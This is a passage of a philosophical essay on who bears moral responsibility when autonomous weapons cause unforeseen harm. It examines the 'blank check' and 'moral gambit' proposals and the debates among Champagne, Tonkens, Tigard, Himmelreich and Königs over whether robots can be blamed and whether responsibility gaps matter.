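- **Consequences:** she understands the effect, its moral value, and the praise or blame that may follow.
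- **Choice:** she has some freedom to choose among different actions.

They set the last condition aside as a general question about free will. The other three are hard to meet for weapons that adapt to their surroundings, because nobody can predict everything these weapons will do, even when they work properly. For example, operators who send a reliable drone to map a network of tunnels cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what it will find there.

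Taddeo and Blanchard object that the blank check assigns responsibility only "nominally", picking out an officer more by her role than by her intentions, decisions and actions. They think this risks creating scapegoats. Their objection applies to the passage in the 2015 paper that makes acceptance a condition of high office, but they overlook the signer's informed decision to deploy the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens reply briefly that moral practices can change, so people may come to see blank checks as natural. This does not answer the objection, since people can also get used to unfair blame.

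In a moral gambit, people design, develop or use a weapon knowing that it may do something unforeseen. They hope that it won't, but accept moral responsibility if it does. The two proposals differ in several ways:

| | Blank check | Moral gambit |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | A high-ranking person, or whoever activates the robot | Everyone who intentionally takes part in designing, developing or using the weapon |
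| Can acceptance come with a job? | Yes, if the person takes the job freely | No |
| Which weapons | Strictly autonomous ones, including lethal ones | Unpredictable, adaptive ones, but only if non-lethal |
| What the person accepts | Praise, blame and punishment | Praise and blame, leaving legal punishment aside |

Taddeo and Blanchard exclude lethal weapons because the person accepting responsibility would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and using a weapon that selects human targets unpredictably does not respect this immunity. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that any killing by the enemy will be intentional and within the rules of war. However, Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, so a weapon they count as non-lethal may still kill someone unexpectedly. They require armies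 to reduce this risk as far as possible, but leave the acceptable level of risk to further work.

Taddeo and Blanchard also recommend safeguards, including interpretable systems, technically informed decision-makers and ethical audits. These would help a commander to be careful, but she still would not have intended an outcome that nobody could foresee, or understood it in advance. Taddeo and Blanchard consider it unfair to ask people to take responsibility for every unpredictable action, so they rely on voluntary acceptance to make it fair. The gambit therefore has better safeguards and a narrower scope than the blank check, but Kiener's objection applies to it too. Champagne and Tonkens see little difference between the two, and describe signing a blank check as accepting a "moral gambit".

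### Armies and international rules

Chomanski doubts that responsibility would mean much in practice under the gambit. He imagines a senior officer, Jay, who accepts responsibility for a non-lethal weapon that then unpredictably causes significant damage. Chomanski argues that Jay should face some adverse consequence, legal or otherwise, unless there are excellent reasons against it. He expects the army to let Jay off, as the Pentagon did with those involved in the Kabul strike. He also doubts outsiders would intervene, because voters and politicians know little about foreign policy and only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010. Jay's responsibility would then be nominal, which is the same complaint Taddeo and Blanchard make about the blank check.

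The ethical audits could also add to the excessive caution that Chomanski fears, if officers put off using a weapon until an audit is finished. He concludes only that these drawbacks need more research, not that armies should abandon the gambit.

Weak enforcement is arguably an even bigger problem for the blank check, because the agreement includes punishment, though a massacre would probably attract more scrutiny than non-lethal damage. But an officer can deserve blame without receiving it. Chomanski's evidence therefore concerns whether these agreements would deter anyone or satisfy victims, and does not settle whether signing makes a person blameworthy.

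In 2015, Champagne and Tonkens suggested surveying serving officers. A survey could show how many officers were willing to sign, and so whether an army that followed the rule could use the weapons at all, but it could not show that those who signed would deserve punishment.

The United Nations has so far addressed responsibility in general terms. In 2019 its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons stated that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that this should be considered throughout a weapon's life cycle. This principle rules out blaming the robot, but it does not specify which human should answer or require anyone to accept responsibility in advance. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. These could require armies to name a commander for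 each weapon and give her duties to test it, supervise it and explain any harm it does. She would be at fault if she neglected those duties. Governments could agree on this without deciding whether a blank check makes a careful commander blameworthy.

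## Whether robots can be blamed, and whether the gap needs closing

An army needs a volunteer to take the blame for harm a robot causes only if the robot itself cannot fairly be blamed and it would be a serious loss if no one were blamed. Champagne has defended both claims against other philosophers.

### Tigard's case for holding machines responsible

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard, then at the Technical University of Munich, argued that people could hold robots responsible in a limited sense. The paper contrasts two views of responsibility. On one, responsibility is a process in which people respond to each other with blame, praise, resentment and gratitude, and these responses determine who is responsible. This view owes much to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". On the other, responsibility is an objective property that people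 try to detect through their responses.

Tigard did not fully commit to either view, but he relied on the process view to argue that moral practices can adapt to machines. He expected machines to recognise and learn from human anger and gratitude, perhaps as well as they learn from ordinary commands. Blaming such a machine would have a point, because it would change what the machine does next. He also thought that treating some AI systems as if they were moral subjects could help people keep their concern for each other.

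He agreed that only fully functioning adult humans have moral agency in the ordinary sense, and that the responsibility his mechanisms assign to "diverse objects" differs from the robust responsibility of people. In a note he added that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

An army could apply this to the drone that bombs surrendering soldiers and correct it in a way that resembles blame. Champagne and Tonkens had answered a similar suggestion in 2015, writing that reprogramming a violent robot may prevent the next atrocity but leaves the first one unpunished. This reply works only if punishment matters for its own sake as well as for what it prevents.

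### The impostor nurse and the accused traveller

In a reply to Tigard the same year, Champagne argued that "being held responsible is not being responsible". People normally hold someone responsible because they think she is, but someone who is responsible remains so even if nobody ever finds out. A killer, for example, becomes a murderer when he commits the murder, whether or not anyone calls him one.

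Champagne cites a news story from Quebec about a woman who worked as a hospital nurse for 20 years, including in the operating room, until an official noticed that the age listed under her licence number was not hers. The hospital dismissed her. The president of Quebec's order of nurses called the case very serious because she could have harmed patients, although Champagne assumes that nobody could point to any incompetence. He concludes that people want real nurses, not people who merely perform like nurses, and that they will want real responsibility too.

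The story shows that people care about more than performance. But it is odd evidence for Champagne's further claim that no social practice can alter the facts behind moral judgements. A licensing body decides who counts as a nurse, so part of what the woman lacked was a status that a social practice confers.

Champagne's other example avoids this difficulty. Chinese officials arrest an innocent tourist for espionage and ask him where a secret briefcase is. He says he doesn't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts the story, and over a billion people blame him. Their blaming him doesn't mean he knows where the briefcase is. Champagne argues that a robot likewise lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy, no matter how many people blame it or how human its answers sound.

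This refutes the idea that blaming someone enough makes them responsible, but Tigard's argument does not depend on that idea. The practices Strawson described include withdrawing blame from someone who turns out not to have done the deed, so the tourist is innocent by that standard too.

Champagne is more persuasive about what robots lack. People expect a responsible agent to explain its actions, and he cites roboticists who found that the parts of a robot's model that win the most trust are not necessarily the parts that make it perform best. Even if a robot could explain an action, then, its explanation may have little to do with what produced the action. He also objects to Tigard's remark that some who are punished "suffer the consequences" without experiencing suffering as natural moral agents do. A robot suffers consequences only in the sense that a car suffers damage. Champagne follows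 Sparrow in holding that punishment requires a target that can suffer, so he concludes that the blank check must end with a human being.

In his rejoinder, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard accepted that AI systems are not close enough to humans to bear the same sorts of responsibility. He still held that attitudes and practices come first, and that responsibility belongs primarily to the human moral community, even if that community now contains artificial agents. He also pointed to Champagne's statement that "once the jury has found one guilty, one is (and thus was) guilty", which he took to support his own view that practices create responsibility. Champagne more likely meant that a proper trial reveals guilt, since he says in the same passage that all human judgement is fallible. But on that reading the sentence is false as written, because proper trials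 sometimes convict innocent people.

Champagne had also predicted that people would keep the objective view because they have held it for so long. Tigard replied that Strawson's enormous influence shows otherwise. Neither point helps show which view is true. By the end of the exchange, both philosophers agreed that robots do not deserve blame in the way people do. They still disagreed about whether correcting a robot and responding to it with something like anger should count as holding it responsible.

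### The pig at Falaise

In 2023 Champagne and Tonkens compared pretense, or blaming a robot as if it cared, to medieval animal trials. In 1386 the Norman town of Falaise put a new suit of men's clothes on a pig that had harmed infants and hanged the animal before a crowd. Such trials may have relieved people's anger and affirmed their values, but Champagne and Tonkens find it strange to say that the trials did justice, especially if the pig's owner went free.

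They also accuse defenders of pretense of selectively ignoring facts. A society could "solve" illiteracy by acting as if illiterate people were not people, but nobody would accept this, so anyone who sets aside the facts about robots must explain why facts matter elsewhere. A fairly simple answer is that pretending illiterate people are not people wrongs them, whereas pretending that a robot cares need not wrong anyone. The case of the owner who goes free is a better objection, because there the pretense does wrong the victims.

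The comparison with corporations is harder to answer. Tigard noted that courts fine corporations even though a corporation cannot respond as a guilty person would. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott suggests treating robots likewise, as members of the legal community but not the moral one. Champagne and Tonkens reply, as they did in 2015, that human beings eventually feel a corporation's fine. In 2023 they added a distinction between outright pretense, in which no human suffers, and mixed approaches, in which punishing the robot also affects its developers, owners or users. The objection about the pig's owner does not apply to mixed approaches. But it is unclear what trying the robot adds in these cases, since a court could penalise the owner directly.

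A robot that could suffer would fall outside the proposal, because a court might be able to punish the robot itself. Champagne and Tonkens treat the capacity to suffer as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, so the robot would also have to meet conditions such as acting intentionally. This exception may be hard to apply. Champagne argued in a 2021 paper that felt experience contributes nothing to the functions we associate with thinking, and that even a perfect copy of human behaviour would not prove that a machine has a mind. If so, an army could not determine from a robot's behaviour whether it can suffer, and therefore whether it needs a human signer. In 2023 he and Tonkens answered that people know what robots are like because people built them. This is less convincing for a system that acquires much of its structure through learning, since its makers did not specify that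 structure and may not understand it.

### Responsibility found and responsibility made

Champagne's reply to Tigard seems to conflict with his own blank check proposal. He wrote in the reply that social practices cannot alter the facts that constrain correct moral judgements. But the blank check depends on an agreement linking a commander to a robot's acts, and he and Tonkens wrote in 2015 that such links are "made, not found".

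The best way to reconcile the two is to separate the capacities a person needs to be responsible from her link to a particular act. No agreement can give a robot feelings or understanding, but a commander already has both, so the agreement only has to connect her to what the robot does. Whether she signed is a fact that a mob can neither create nor erase. The impostor nurse fits this account well, because although society invented nursing licences, whether a woman holds one does not depend on what her patients believe.

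The limit that Champagne and Tonkens put on vouching also fits this account. Someone else can answer for the robot because, unlike the Pope, it does not already answer for itself.

This removes the contradiction, because a practice can add new facts without altering the old ones. A signature can make it true that the commander owes the victims an explanation or compensation, just as a promise creates an obligation. But Champagne's examples concern blame, and they count against him here. The tourist is blameless because he lacks the relevant mental states. If he had signed a form before his trip agreeing to take the blame for any spying by other tourists, he would still not know where the briefcase was or be a spy. A commander who took every reasonable care is in much the same position after the massacre, since she neither intended it nor knew it would happen.

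The lack of anyone else to blame does not make a volunteer blameworthy either. Nobody is to blame for a hurricane, and a mayor who promised to take the blame for next year's hurricanes would not deserve it. The commander differs from the mayor because she released the machine. If that makes her blameworthy, it is because of the risk she took, and Kiener's objection to the blank check rested on the same point.

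### A commander who controls the risk

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap for the commander's signature to fill. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders already have enough control to be responsible. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
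- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. She did not control that bombing, because in similar situations the drone would have chosen another target or none. Himmelreich argues that she did control a "probabilistic outcome", in which the drone is deployed and bombs some targets or none, meaning that she controlled whether anyone ran the risk.

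Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but he is plainly responsible. The killer also has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a case without them. The head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the rescue is risky. It fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the service must answer for the decision, even if it was the right one.

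The rescue case also shows the limits of the argument. Himmelreich counts someone as responsible if she must explain her decision and perhaps apologise, but he accepts that she may not be blameworthy. That depends on such things as the evidence she had and whether she was reckless. The drone's victims would therefore have someone to question, but not necessarily to punish. If a responsibility gap means that nobody can fairly be blamed, there may still be one when the commander was careful.

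Himmelreich's argument covers weapons that go rogue. He thinks the commander's control is the same whether the drone mistook the soldiers for legitimate targets or meant to kill illegitimate ones, because she took both risks when she deployed it. Champagne's 2025 claim that a strictly autonomous robot's acts are causally uncoupled from its origins does not rebut this argument. Even if the robot's choice is independent of the commander, she still decided to release it. Champagne and Tonkens rely on nearly the same thought in 2023, when they argue that pressing the "on" button lays "quite a bit of blame" on the person who pressed it. On Himmelreich's account, the commander must answer for the risk whether or not she has signed an agreement to accept blame.

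Kiener went further in 2024, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. On this view, the difficulty is practical, because many people are answerable and the drone's designers, testers and commander could each blame the others. Naming one of them in advance would still be useful, but as a way to organise responsibility that already exists.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not to the technology. This is plausible for existing weapons, because armies can decide who tests them, who deploys them and who investigates when they go wrong. Good institutions would find more of the people at fault, but they would not find a culprit when harm occurred even though everyone had done their job properly.

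### Whether a gap is a problem by definition

Peter Königs accepted in 2022 that such cases may occur, but wrote that "we need not be too concerned about them". He argued that gaps can plausibly arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. A negligent manufacturer, programmer or operator is to blame however autonomous the machine was, so people would still have a reason to prevent harm.

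Champagne replied in 2025 that this position contradicts itself, because the term "responsibility gap" already implies a problem. He compares it to "calamity", which implies loss and suffering, whereas a hurricane far out at sea may bother nobody. Being able to assign responsibility is good because it helps deter people from causing harm, so being unable to assign it is bad. He writes that "responsibility" and "gap" together give "problem", just as "unmarried" and "male" together give "bachelor". If Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", nobody could have said that it exists but is not a problem.

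Königs had anticipated this argument. He wrote that if an absence of responsibility must be problematic to count as a responsibility gap, he would answer that "responsibility gaps do not exist at all". Champagne says he would count this outright denial as progress because it is at least consistent.

But this would change only the label. If everyone called these cases "robot harms without a culprit", Königs could still say that they occur and are no great worry, and Champagne would still have to explain why they are so bad. The value of assigning responsibility also doesn't show that its absence is always bad. Nobody is to blame for a landslide, for example, but the lack of someone to blame is not a further misfortune. Himmelreich assumes for the sake of argument that gaps are morally problematic, but he doubts that they are a problem as such and notes that his own definition seems to cover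 harm done by animals.

Champagne also makes arguments that do not depend on the definition. He compares autonomous robots to sociopaths, who are unmoved by blame, and points out that people can avoid building the robots. He also doubts that anyone could be negligent in the way Königs describes, because a manufacturer cannot foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot will do. The robot's bad behaviour is therefore not evidence that the manufacturer was careless.

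Releasing the robot could still be careless, as Champagne's own illustration suggests. Huzeyfe Demirtas, who takes a view similar to Königs's, compares a soldier who deploys AI to one who shoots an arrow after taking all reasonable precautions. Champagne prefers the example of the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who choose their own direction. He asks whether anyone could justly hold a police officer responsible for where these bullets went. If the officer knew what was in the gun, many people would say yes because firing it was reckless, which supports Königs's view.

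At his most cautious, Champagne claims only that the gap is a problem for philosophers, like the relation between mind and body. That claim is easy to accept, but it gives an army no reason to make a commander sign an acceptance of blame.

A better argument for closing the gap would start from what victims lose when nobody is to blame. Champagne and Tonkens touched on this in 2023 when they discussed restitution, in which the wrongdoer compensates the victim and nobody has to be punished. They accept that many societies have remained stable this way, but think it bypasses justice. People who share this view will see a loss in a massacre without a culprit. Others may think the relatives have received what justice requires if they get the truth, an apology and compensation, and if anyone negligent is blamed. Champagne's definition does not settle which view is right.

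### Unpredictable machines and strict autonomy

The dispute with Königs also depends on which machines create gaps. Champagne requires strict autonomy for a gap, but his evidence comes from ordinary machine learning. He uses Matthias's lift example, argues that training inclines a robot without compelling it, and cites a finding that larger neural networks can worsen unpredictable mismatches with human values.

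None of this amounts to free will. A loaded die is inclined towards six without having to land on it, and nobody thinks the die chooses. Sparrow likewise wrote in 2007 that mere randomness does not support a claim to autonomy. Champagne's rule that the manufacturer must have had no input in the deed also seems to exclude trained systems, because people choose the data, the goal and when training stops. Their input may be hard to trace to a single deed, but that difficulty of proof does not show that the machine acted freely.

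If Champagne relaxed the standard so that unpredictable learning systems qualified, his argument would apply to real weapons. But he could no longer say that their makers have no influence on what they do, and Königs's point about negligence would apply again. If he keeps the strict standard, the makers may be as powerless as he says, but by his own account nobody has yet built a robot that meets it.

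After a massacre by a trained weapon, investigators could ask who selected the data, who tested the weapon and who deployed it, and they might find someone at fault. If everyone had taken reasonable care, people would still owe the victims' relatives an answer, but nobody would deserve their blame.
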